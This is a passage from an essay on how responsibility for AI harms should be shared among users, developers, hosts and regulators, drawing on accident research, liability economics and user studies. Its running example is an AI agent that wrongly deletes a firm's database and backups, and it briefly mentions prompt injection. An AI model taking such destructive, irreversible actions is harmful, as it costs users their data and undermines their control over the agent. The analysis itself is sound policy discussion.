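Individuals still have some duties in managing older risks such as car crashes and house fires. Drivers have to pass a test, and householders have to keep their chimneys clean. The comparison supports sharing the work but doesn't settle how much of it users should do. People may also distrust whoever offers to take it over. *Would US citizens accept cybersecurity deresponsibilization?* (2023) reports that many respondents lacked confidence in the government's competence or benevolence, which could make its efforts to relieve them of responsibility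 futile.

### How safety researchers explain accidents

Sasse and colleagues thought that security was repeating a mistake that designers of dangerous machinery had made until the late 1980s. They had in mind the work of James Reason, a British psychologist who studied errors in aviation, medicine and industry. In *Human Error: Models and Management* (2000), Reason contrasted two ways of dealing with mistakes. Those who take the person approach attribute mistakes to forgetfulness, inattention or carelessness, and respond with training, posters, warnings and discipline. Those who take the system approach expect people to make mistakes, even in the best organisations, and look for the conditions that make mistakes likely and for defences that limit the damage.

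One of Reason's arguments for the system approach is that errors recur. If the same circumstances lead one nurse after another to make the same mistake, replacing the nurse won't help. He pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. Some of the holes are slips by people on the spot. Others are what he called latent conditions, such as understaffing or a badly placed alarm, which managers and designers create long before anything goes wrong.

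*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that this picture makes failure look too random. The criticism matters because the reassuringly low estimate of the chance that every layer fails at once assumes that the layers fail independently. If Priya's firm gave the agent a password to everything and never set up separate backups because it was in a hurry, both holes had the same cause.

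Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has flown airliners, argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* that people do what makes sense to them at the time, given what they know, what they are trying to achieve and where their attention is. In his view, investigators haven't explained an act until they can show why it made sense to the person who did it. They find this difficult because they already know the outcome, which makes the crucial clue look obvious.

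Priya's thirty-first approval is a good example. Because we know this prompt was the dangerous one, we wonder how she could have missed three letters. But she had just approved thirty prompts, correctly each time. Saying she should have looked harder doesn't explain why she approved this one. She did so because the first thirty were harmless and the last one differed so little from them. Dekker's rule is only about explanation, though, and an act can make sense to the person who does it and still be wrong.

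Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, adds that an accident can happen even when no part of a system has failed. Her example in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the lander's legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which was normal for those legs. The software took the signal to mean that the craft had landed and shut off the engines while it was still high above the ground. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but nobody had accounted for how they would interact.

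In the PocketOS case, too, the access token was valid and the host carried out a valid command. Investigators who look only for a faulty part will find the agent, which did choose the wrong action, and overlook the decision to let one command delete both the data and its backups.

### Air France Flight 447

When a partly automated system fails, the person nearest to the controls may take all the blame, despite having had limited control over the system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because taking the blame protects the technology's reputation. One of her main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board.

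Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured the plane's airspeed. Without a reliable speed reading, the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly the plane. The protections that normally stop a pilot from stalling the plane also switched off. A plane stalls when it flies so slowly, or with its nose so high, that the wings no longer hold it up. The two pilots in the cockpit at the time had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus planes, where they monitored the computers more than they steered.

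One of the pilots pulled back on the stick and raised the nose, and a recorded voice announced a stall. Every pilot learns to lower the nose in a stall, but he kept pulling back while his colleague pushed forward. Neither knew what the other was doing, because the two sticks in an Airbus don't move together.

The nose then rose so far that the computer rejected its readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct move, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

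French investigators listed the frozen tubes, the design of the warnings, the crew's training and the crew's responses among the causes. Elish found that American news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN didn't mention until well into its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this plane.

Elish argues that the rules made blaming the pilots almost inevitable. US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls. Regulators also certify an autopilot as working correctly if it hands over to the pilot with the required notice. This autopilot had done so, so the pilots were officially the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned.

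The pilots did make a fatal error, which Elish doesn't deny, and she acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall. As evidence about blame, she gives examples of press coverage but does not measure it. Calling blame misplaced also requires some view of where it belongs. The concept is most useful after an accident, for asking whether the person blamed had as much control as the blame implies.

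People don't always blame the operator. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the hospital technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and that months of investigation had pointed to the manufacturer before the story became public. If this explains why the technicians escaped blame, operators are most likely to be blamed when they could see some sign of trouble, even one they could not interpret. An approval prompt puts users in that position and also leaves a record of their click.

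Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how people divide blame between humans and machines in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020). They described hypothetical accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared the driving. If only one of the two had made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one. If both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries may be too lenient towards faulty automation, and that national safety rules might work better than leaving the standards to the courts.

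An accident of this kind happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver was looking down, and federal investigators later concluded that her phone had distracted her. They also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. Elish reports that within days of the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors eventually charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver was at fault, which made it easy to overlook that Uber was too.

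### From cockpits to chatbots

Kroll and colleagues apply these lessons to AI in "Unsafe at Any AUC". The title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book about car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and AUC is a common measure of model performance. They argue that AI developers treat safety as a property of the model that such scores can measure, when it also depends on everything around the model. Under the heading "Kick the Can", they criticise the habit of pushing hard decisions down to operators and users, so that a bad outcome counts as misuse or a failure to follow procedure.

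In one example, a hospital adopts a medical chatbot and makes a nurse the "human in the loop", who has to approve its recommendations. The chatbot recommends medicines that are dangerous for the patient, and the hospital blames the nurse for not catching the error. Nobody has asked whether the chatbot suited the job, or whether the nurse had the information to judge its advice. AI companies do something similar when their terms of use hold customers responsible for everything an agent does.

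Kroll and colleagues trace the habit of blaming users to early factories, where owners and machine makers blamed workers for their injuries. They quote a design principle from 1915: if safety depends on an action by the operator, the machine should make that action "mechanically necessary" before the operator can go on. A press that won't start until the worker has closed the guard follows this principle.

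An approval prompt only appears to follow it. The agent waits for the user to click, but the user protects the database by reading the command, and the prompt doesn't require that. If Priya had to type the name of the database before the agent could delete it, she would at least have to look at the name.

Most of this argument rests on analogy, and the analogy fits some uses of AI better than others. The pilots of Flight 447 had minutes to act, in the dark, with alarms sounding. An AI agent can do damage even faster, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. But a lawyer with a week to check ten citations still has control, so he fits Elish's definition poorly and the case for blaming him remains strong.

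### Who experts and the public think should act

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then change their answers. 214 of the experts completed all three rounds. The survey covered 24 AI risks, from fraud to AI-assisted weapons. For the risks within their expertise, the experts rated how vulnerable each of seven groups was and how responsible each group was for addressing the risk.

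The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study judged users and other affected people to be the most vulnerable, with typical ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. They rated both groups as at most moderately responsible, and one expert wrote that making affected people responsible "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". Developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies scored 4 or 5 for responsibility. Later in the paper, Saeri and colleagues describe users as bearing "moderate to high" responsibility for many risks, which is hard to reconcile with their own results.

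At least part of the public seems to agree. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, asked 960 Americans in August 2025 who should address the potential harms of generative AI. People answered in their own words and could name more than one party. Regulators or government came up in 48.9% of the answers, AI companies in 46.7% and end users in 11.6%. Nearly 30% of participants thought the work should be shared.

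Both studies measure opinion, so they can't show who is able to prevent harm. Saeri and colleagues combined obligation, ability and causal influence in a single responsibility score, so a rating of 4 might mean that a developer could fix a problem, that it ought to, or that it caused the problem. Many of their 24 risks, such as the concentration of power, threaten whole societies, and few people would expect a user to handle those. The ratings are therefore less useful for deciding who should answer for a deleted database.

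Li and colleagues recruited their participants online, and 93% of them already used generative AI, so they don't represent the country. People also answer an open question with what comes to mind first, and someone who wrote "the government" might have agreed that users should check the AI's answers if anyone had asked. Li and colleagues cite an earlier survey of US adults by David and colleagues, in which people assigned more responsibility to governments and individuals than to corporations. The two surveys had similar results for governments but different results on whether companies or individuals should do more.

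### Whether anyone is still accountable

Critics of the system approach worry that if every error has a cause in the system, nobody will be held accountable. Safety researchers' usual reply is "just culture", which Reason described in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). In a just culture, people can report their mistakes without fear of punishment, and they also know the difference between honest error and unacceptable conduct such as recklessness or sabotage. An organisation that punishes every mistake soon stops hearing about them, so it can't fix their causes.

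To find the line, Reason recommends a substitution test. If someone else with the same training might well have done the same thing in the same situation, blaming the individual achieves little. Priya's firm could try this by giving ten other programmers the same thirty-one prompts. If seven of them approve the last one, the prompts need changing. If all ten refuse it, Priya should explain why she approved it.

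Sasse and colleagues add a useful rule, that employers should punish behaviour rather than its consequences. An employee who shares her password has done the same thing whether or not a thief later uses it. If Priya's firm really wants its programmer to read every command, it should object whenever she approves one unread, even when nothing goes wrong. It would probably soon discover that nobody reads every command.

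A harder version of the objection is that Dekker's rule also applies to executives. The designer who let the prompt cut off long names presumably had a deadline, and so did her manager, so their decisions made sense to them too. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many people share responsibility, it can end up with none of them. Organisations can partly address this by settling in advance who makes which decision. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations with strong safety records that spread safety duties widely but assign accountability for decisions clearly. Strict product liability addresses the rest of the problem, because it can apply even if every employee of a company acted sensibly.

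Just culture also works best inside an organisation. An airline that hears about a pilot's mistake can change its training, and it has a strong reason to, because it owns the planes. A man who combines two medicines on a chatbot's advice has no employer to report to, and the developer may never hear about him. Just culture is a sound principle for judging individual consumers, but somebody outside the company would have to make sure that the developer learns from their mistakes.

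### The "strongest link"

Some security professionals have tried to improve the old slogan by reversing it. In 2017, a speaker from Britain's NCSC gave a talk called "People: The Strongest Link". The idea is that employees notice things software misses and will report them if they feel trusted. The new slogan is kinder, and there is some truth in it, since Adams and Sasse found that most users were security-conscious when they could see the need.

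Calling users the strongest link instead of the weakest can still leave them with just as much work. A company may send its staff on the same course about fake emails whichever label it uses. Whether such training works is a question for trials, but even good advice takes time to follow. The computer scientist Cormac Herley has argued that this time can cost users more than the attacks would.

A better test of a policy is whether it leaves users with less to do, or at least with something they can manage. Sasse and colleagues recommended a single login for all of a company's systems, which would have left a BT employee with one password to remember instead of 16. With a button for reporting suspicious emails, users only have to click once, and they don't have to be right. A notice telling Priya she is the last line of defence only gives her more to read. If the host keeps deleted data for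 a week, she doesn't have to do anything extra.

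## The case for dividing responsibility by who can prevent harm most cheaply

People who take this third position on AI risk want the loss to fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Sometimes that will be the user or the developer, and sometimes another company. In Priya's case, a court might make her host pay for the lost database, regardless of who clicked or who designed the prompt, because the host could have saved it at so little cost.

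### The cheapest cost avoider

The idea comes from the Yale law professor Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, as far as it fairly can. Precautions can therefore go too far. For example, almost nobody wants a speed limit of five miles an hour, even though it would save many lives.

Calabresi would place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents, and to pay for the damage when prevention would cost more. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman, in *The Costs of the Costs of Accidents*, called Calabresi's book the most important in fifty years on the theory of tort, the law of compensation for wrongful harm.

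Judge Learned Hand used a similar calculation in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). He held that a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm, meaning the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* discusses the problems with this formula. One practical problem is that the judge has to compare the costs. Calabresi and Hirschoff suggested in 1972 that the judge need only decide which party was in the best position to make that comparison and act on it. The developer of an AI system can find out what it would cost to redesign an approval prompt, which a judge may never learn.

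### When both sides can take care

Making one party pay for all the harm works well if nobody else could have done much to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of a surgeon who performs the wrong procedure on an anaesthetised patient. In most accidents both sides can do something to prevent harm, so making only one side pay creates moral hazard, because the other has less reason to take care.

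Shavell finds two rules that give both sides a reason to take care. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it was careless, so it takes care, and users do too because they bear any remaining losses. Under strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, the company pays unless the user was careless, so users take care to keep their right to compensation.

Negligence and strict liability have different effects on how much people use a product. Under negligence, a careful taxi driver owes nothing to the pedestrians he hits, so fares don't cover the cost of those accidents and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover it, but pedestrians who take due care no longer have a reason to walk less. Shavell proves that when the parties are strangers, no liability rule of this kind can lead both to the right amount of activity, because each would have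 to bear the whole loss. He recommends strict liability when limiting the dangerous activity matters more than limiting the victims' activity, which may be why the law applies it to people who keep wild animals.

If the victims are customers, the best rule depends on what they know. In Shavell's results below for services and goods that people use up, "yes" means that the rule leads to the lowest total cost.

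| What customers know | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability | Strict liability with contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller's risk | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Only the average risk | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Not even the average | No | No | No | Yes |

The middle row matters most for AI companies' terms of use. Shavell imagines diners who know how often restaurants in general give people food poisoning but can't tell which kitchens are clean. A restaurant that cleans its kitchen can't charge more for it, so none does. The risk stays too high even though every diner has knowingly accepted it. Shavell concludes that courts should not let sellers in that position argue that their customers assumed the risk. Similarly, most people know that chatbots make mistakes, but few could say which one makes the fewest about medicines.

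The last row becomes less favourable if customers own a product and decide how often to use it. If the maker of a power mower pays for every accident that happens despite the owner's care, the owner has no reason to mow less often. An AI agent on a flat monthly subscription is more like the mower than a restaurant meal. Shavell finds that none of the four rules is fully efficient if users of such a product also misjudge its risk.

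### What "weakest link" means in economics

Economists have given the phrase "weakest link" an exact meaning. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three ways people's separate efforts can combine to produce a shared benefit. Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied them to computer systems, using the example of a city defended by walls. If the defence depends on the overall strength of one wall, the builders' efforts add up. If attackers can climb over the wall's lowest point, only the smallest effort counts. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

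Suppose there are two parties, a user and a developer. Each chooses an effort *x*, which costs it *c* per unit, and each gains *v* if the system works. The probability that the system works is *P(F)*, where *F* is the combined effort. Each party's payoff is then

*v × P(F) − c × x*

and *F* is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the two efforts. More effort always helps, but each unit helps less than the one before. A party working alone would stop when the next unit added just enough to the probability of success to cover its cost, or when *P′(F) = c/v*.

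Suppose the probability of failure is *e* to the power −*F*. A party is then willing to work until that probability falls to *c/v*, its cost per unit of effort divided by its gain from a working system. If the user gains $8 from a working system and pays $4 per unit of effort, she would stop at a 50% chance of failure. If the developer gains $20 and pays $2, it would stop at 10%.

When safety depends on the sum of both parties' efforts, the developer works until the chance of failure is 10%, and the user does nothing because she would have settled for 50%. Varian finds that the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the other free rides. The developer still does too little, because it ignores the $8 the user stands to lose. If it counted her loss as well as its own, it would continue until the chance of failure was 2/28, or about 7%. The wrong party may also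 do the work. If the user stood to lose $100 instead of $8, she would do all of it, although each unit costs her twice as much as it costs the developer.

In the minimum case, effort beyond what the other party puts in is wasted, so each party matches the other up to its own stopping point. They could get stuck at any equal level of effort, including zero. Varian expects them to reach the highest level both will accept, which here is the user's stopping point, with a 50% chance of failure. The best joint result would be a 6/28, or about 21%, chance of failure, because each improvement requires effort from both parties.

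In this case the user is the weakest link, but only because effort costs her a lot compared with what she gains. This can be true even if she is careful and well trained. If the developer redesigned the task so that a unit of effort cost her $1 instead of $4, she would work until the chance of failure fell to 12.5%.

When security depends on the maximum effort, one party does all the work, because a second, lower wall is useless. Varian says it will be the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost. That is true in the example, but if the two ratios are close, the other party could just as well do everything, since neither gains by duplicating the other's work. The total cost is lowest when the party with the lowest cost does the work.

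Hirshleifer found that people come closer to the ideal under the minimum rule than under the sum rule, and fall furthest short under the maximum rule. Nobody can free ride on a weakest link, because anyone who does less immediately makes things worse for himself. He thought this helped to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing his duty. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), players who moved in turn behaved much as the theory predicts under all three rules, while the behavior of players who chose at the same time matched the predictions only partly.

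### Which liability rule works

In the sum case, where reliability depends on everyone's combined effort, Varian recommends strict liability for the party with the lowest cost of effort. If the developer must cover the user's $8 loss whenever the system fails, it has $28 at stake instead of $20 and works until the chance of failure is 7%. (Varian prints this payment with a plus sign instead of a minus, but his conclusion is right.) The user does nothing because she gets her $8 either way, and she should do nothing because the developer can do the same work for half the cost.

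The same rule would fail badly in the minimum case, because a fully compensated user would still do nothing and the system would be only as good as her effort. Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule. The court sets a standard of care at the ideal level, and a party that falls below it pays the other's losses. If the developer meets the standard and the user doesn't, she risks losing her own $8 and owing the developer $20, so she is better off meeting the standard. Negligence also works in the sum case, and for any other way of combining efforts, as long as the court can determine the right standard and who met it.

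If users are literally the weakest link, there is reason to hold both them and the developer to a standard of care, and to keep the users' standard low if taking care is burdensome for them.

Varian also considers what happens if one party moves first, as a developer does when it ships a product with its settings already chosen. In the sum case, that party can sometimes leave the work to the other. Suppose a contract limits the developer's stake to $8. If the developer does the work, the chance of failure falls to 25% and its payoff is about $3.20. If it does nothing and the user does what is worthwhile for her, the chance of failure is 50%, but the developer's payoff is $4. The developer therefore leaves the work to her, even though she does it less well and at twice the cost per unit.

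### How the models fit the five situations

Layered security belongs to the sum case. If the layers fail independently, the chance that they all fail is the product of their individual chances of failure. On the curve used above, adding efforts together multiplies the chances of failure in the same way.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about two medicines. Either the developer's work on accuracy or his own call to a pharmacist can protect him from a wrong answer, and the developer can improve the answer for everyone who asks the same question. But if he takes a third medicine and doesn't mention it, the chatbot can't give a reliable answer however accurate it is. For that part of the task, the weaker of their two efforts limits the result. He should give the facts he has, and the developer can make that easier by having the chatbot ask about other medicines.

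If the host can restore Priya's database, how carefully she read the thirty-first prompt hardly matters, so her case is close to the maximum. The cheapest cost avoider is probably the host, or the firm when it issues the agent's password.

Prompt injection is the best example of a true weakest link. If 40 employees connect agents to the same customer files, an attacker needs only one agent that will follow a planted instruction. Varian shows that such a system becomes less reliable as people join it, if being careful is harder for some of them than for others, because the group is more likely to include someone who finds it very hard. Advice to all 40 employees is therefore a poor defence. The firm could instead stop every agent from sending files to outside addresses, which adds a second defence in case an agent follows a planted instruction.

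When users set out to do harm, their effort works against everyone else's. Varian models this as a contest in which reliability depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender's costs are lower relative to its potential loss than the attacker's are relative to his potential gain, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter him. If the attacker has the lower relative costs, he keeps going even though the defender does everything it can. Developers can also be one another's weakest link, because a fraudster refused by three chatbots may get help from a fourth. This is a good argument for holding all developers to one standard.

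The woman whom a landlord's software confused with someone else could hardly have prevented the mistake. Her situation resembles an accident between strangers in which only one side can take care, and Shavell finds strict liability efficient in such cases. The landlord and the software company may still depend on each other. Accurate matching doesn't help if the landlord enters the wrong date of birth, so a court could hold both liable to her and apply a negligence standard between them.

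### A worked example

Suppose an agent has one million users, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of losing $10,000 because of it. About 1,000 of them will lose that amount each year, for a total of $10 million, or $10 per user.

Users could check the agent's work, which would take each of them $6 worth of time a year and prevent 30% of the losses. The developer could instead spend $4 million a year on a fix that prevents 80%. Users could then halve the remaining losses by each buying a backup for 50 cents a year, which relies on a restore function in the fix.

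| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| User check | $6 million | $7 million | $13 million |
| Developer fix | $4 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| Fix and backup | $4.5 million | $1 million | $5.5 million |
| Fix and user check | $10 million | $1.4 million | $11.4 million |

The check costs each user $6 and saves her $3, so users as a group would be better off accepting the losses. The fix costs $4 million and saves $8 million. Once it is in place, the backup costs $500,000 and saves $1 million. Users should therefore be responsible for the backup, but not for the check required by the terms of use.

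Who takes these precautions depends on who bears the losses. If the terms leave all the losses with users, they have no good option, because none of them can buy the fix and the check isn't worth it. The developer will then spend the $4 million on the fix only if it expects to lose customers otherwise. If the developer has to compensate everyone in full, it will make the fix, but users will have no reason to buy the backup. The developer will make the fix and users will buy the backup if it has to compensate only users who kept one, or if it is liable for negligence and the court treats the fix as due care.

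The last two rules differ in who bears the remaining $1 million, which is made up of 100 losses of $10,000. Under strict liability, the developer pays for them and can recover the money by charging every user an extra dollar. Under negligence, the 100 people bear their own losses, even though they and the developer did everything they should have.

All of these numbers are invented, including the 30%, and only trials can show how many mistakes users catch. Small changes can also reverse the answer. With fewer than 500,000 users, the fix would cost more than it saved. The cheapest cost avoider also depends on what everyone else is already doing. The check would be worthwhile for a user with more than $20,000 at stake, but that threshold rises to $100,000 once the fix is in place. If the backup worked just as well without the fix, it would reduce the total to $5.5 million, and the fix would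 add nothing.

### What a user's time is worth

The $6 is the most unusual number in the example, because companies and governments seldom put a price on users' time. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, did so for security advice in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), and concluded that people who ignore such advice are being rational.

He imagines an attack that hits 1% of users each year and takes each victim 10 hours to clear up. That averages six minutes per user per year, or 0.98 seconds a day. Advice that takes each user longer than this to follow takes more time than it saves, even if it prevents every such attack.

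Herley also converts time into money, valuing it at twice the American minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. At that rate, an hour a year from each of 180 million American internet users was worth $2.6 billion, so any advice that took that long to follow had to prevent at least that much harm to be worthwhile. Herley estimates that if users spent just a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of a fake site, the time would cost about a hundred times as much as all losses from phishing. Users' direct losses averaged less than a dollar a year each, partly because banks absorbed most of the money stolen.

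Herley compares the cost of following the advice with total direct losses, as though the advice could prevent all of them. His calculation is persuasive because this assumption favors the advice. But he can't count unmeasured harm, such as the distress a stolen email account may cause or the other people it may expose. Averages also hide the few users for whom an attack would be ruinous. People are right to ignore much of the advice, but that doesn't show that they worked this out or that they ignore the right parts.

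At Herley's rate, the $6 check in the example would take about 25 minutes a year, or four seconds a day. Spending five seconds on each of 20 approval prompts a day would take about ten hours a year, worth nearly $150. That much checking may be reasonable for Priya, whose firm could lose $100,000, but not for someone whose agent sorts holiday photographs.

Herley's later paper, *More is Not the Answer*, adds that the total effort asked of users grows with the number of users, while the work of a repair behind the scenes hardly grows at all. In his example, an attacker steals a company's file of scrambled passwords and guesses at them on his own computer. The company can ask every customer for a stronger password or protect the file better. Herley estimates that two billion people spending five seconds a day typing passwords use up about 1,389 working years every day. A billion people now use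 AI, so one extra confirmation each would take up a comparable amount of time.

### Shared responsibility tables

Cloud companies have for years divided security work with their customers under what they call shared responsibility models. Amazon Web Services is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning its buildings, machines and networks. Customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud, which includes their data and who has access to it. Customers have less security work to do when they rent more of the system ready-made.

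Microsoft publishes a similar table for AI, with separate layers for the platform that runs the model, the application built on it and the way people use it. A company that builds its own application on a rented model has to secure that application, while one that buys a finished assistant is mainly responsible for the usage layer, including staff training and access rules.

These tables help identify jobs that nobody has taken on. They also come fairly close to Calabresi's principle, because the party that controls a setting can usually change it most cheaply. But the vendor decides how to divide the work, and it doesn't have to show that customers can do their share at a reasonable cost. For example, a table can list "staff training" as a single item without showing how many hours it takes or whether it helps.

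A table of separate duties also works badly when those duties interact. At PocketOS, the startup was responsible for the access token and the host for the deletion command, but the two together caused the loss. It would be a mistake to stop investigating after finding that one company neglected a duty.

Also, the tables are written for organisations with administrators. A man asking an AI about his medicines has no security team to carry out the customer's responsibilities.

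### Two proposals from 2026

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, the communication researcher Martin Hilbert (2026) proposes that courts use a table of this kind. He divides an AI system into five layers: the objective its makers choose, training, deployment, the user's instructions, and the care people take once the system is running. Someone makes deliberate decisions at every layer, so he rejects the excuse that nobody intended the harmful output. He writes that "it takes a village to raise an AI" and argues that everyone involved owes a duty of care.

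Hilbert would have courts ask what each party intended and whether its decisions caused a kind of harm it could have foreseen, then divide responsibility under the ordinary rules of comparative fault. He compares a developer to a maker of dice, who doesn't choose any particular roll but does choose the odds, and can be held responsible for a design that makes a harmful roll likely. Because victims can rarely see inside a model, he would also have courts presume that a product was defective when it causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company proves otherwise.

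That presumption puts the burden on the party with the information, which Calabresi would probably have liked. But Hilbert divides responsibility by intention and foresight, which can assign more of it to someone other than the cheapest cost avoider. He assigns more responsibility for more specific intent, and nobody in Priya's story made a more specific decision than she did when she approved that one command. The developer could answer that it chose only the odds of such an outcome. Hilbert also suggests that a clear warning may move responsibility from the maker to the user, which makes sense only if the user can do something useful with the warning. His table also leaves out the company that hosts the database, which may have had the cheapest remedy of all.

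Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, are closer to Calabresi. They want regulators to allocate responsibility according to each party's "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity". The "users" they discuss are regulated businesses such as banks, which are deployers in the sense used here. A bank would remain primarily responsible for what its AI agents do, but regulators would also look at the developers and integrators who helped create the risk.

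Reed and colleagues argue that knowledge and control are split between companies. When a bank uses a developer's model, only the developer knows how the model tends to fail, and only the bank knows what it will be used for. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or may not know that they have created a risk, and some risks appear only when several companies' products work together. Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators could require businesses to obtain information and promises from their suppliers, or could regulate the most important suppliers directly. They also conclude that businesses should set technical limits on what an agent can decide, because reviewing its decisions afterwards is not enough.

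Microsoft, which sells AI to such businesses, funded the work. A proposal that keeps the customer primarily responsible would suit the company, though one that brings suppliers under regulation might not.

Both proposals have a problem that Reed and colleagues themselves describe. If responsibility depends on what a company knew, companies have a reason not to monitor their AI closely, because monitoring creates evidence of what they knew, while ignorance gives them a defense. Courts can avoid this by asking what a company could easily have learned. For example, a developer that never counted how many dangerous prompts its users approve without reading could have done so with little effort.

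### What the calculation leaves out

In practice, nobody has a table like the one in the worked example. Developers know roughly what a fix would cost but have little reason to publish the figure, and users can't say what their attention is worth. Hindsight can also make a precaution that nobody took look cheaper to a judge than it would have been. Shavell assumes that courts can tell whether someone took due care.

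The cheapest precaution may not exist yet. Nobody can reliably stop prompt injection today, so a court could hardly find a developer negligent for failing to. Shavell points out that companies under a negligence rule will do too little research into safer technology if the standard of care doesn't include it. Under strict liability, a developer must pay for attacks even when it can't stop them, so it has a reason to look for a way. This argument for strict liability is stronger in AI than in older industries where the precautions are well known, though how companies actually respond to liability is an empirical question.

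Money also can't put every harm right, such as the death of the man killed by the two medicines he took. Shavell's favourable result for strict liability assumes that customers don't mind an accident if they are fully compensated. He concedes that this fails for a risk of death, because people who underestimate the risk will expose themselves to more of it than they would want. And liability won't properly deter a small company that could cause $10 million of harm but has only $1 million to lose. In both cases, rules that apply before anyone is hurt make more sense.

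The arrangement with the lowest total cost may still be unfair to someone. Shavell adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them, and says he has set fairness in distribution aside. Hand's negligence test lets a company skip any precaution that costs more than the harm it would prevent, which leaves a stranger such as the caterer to bear the harm. "Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks" would keep this test for people who deal with each other voluntarily. When outsiders are hurt, it would have the parties share the loss according to how much each contributed to it.

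The stranger may even be the cheapest cost avoider. Suppose the rejected rental applicant could have prevented the confusion by attaching $5 worth of certified records to her application, while the software company would have had to spend $50 per applicant to prevent it. On cost alone, she should provide the records, even though she never chose the software and gained nothing from it. But the person who takes the precaution doesn't have to pay for it. The landlord could ask her for the records and give her the $5.

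## Can users do what is asked of them?

The worked example used an invented figure: users who checked an agent's work prevented 30% of the losses. All three positions depend on the real figure. Asking users to take reasonable care is fair if they catch most mistakes when they do. If they catch few however hard they try, a duty to check mainly determines who gets blamed afterwards. Nobody can identify the cheapest cost avoider without knowing what a user's effort achieves.

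Researchers have measured how well people do three tasks that employers and AI companies give them: spotting deceptive messages, approving an agent's actions, and checking answers. People mostly do poorly, and the few exceptions help explain why.

### Spotting fake emails

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers test their staff with fake ones, and an employee who clicks lands on a page that explains the mistake. Security companies call this embedded training. Trials of it show how well ordinary people watch for rare attacks while busy with something else, as users of AI agents also have to do.

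Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. In each of eight months in 2023, the security team sent a test phishing email to 19,789 employees, using ten different lures overall. The team had randomly divided the employees into five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw a training page. It gave either general tips or advice about that particular email, as either plain text or a question-and-answer exercise. In the fifth group, the control, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

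Averaged over the lures, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the training groups. The lure mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about a suspended Outlook account, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The hospital's compulsory annual security course made no visible difference, since employees who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had not taken it for over a year.

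A gain of 1.7 points helps very little when an attacker needs only one click. Suppose 100 employees receive the same fake email and each has a 10% chance of clicking, independently of the others. The chance that nobody clicks is about 1 in 38,000. If training lowers each person's chance of clicking to 8.3%, the chance that nobody clicks rises to about 1 in 6,000.

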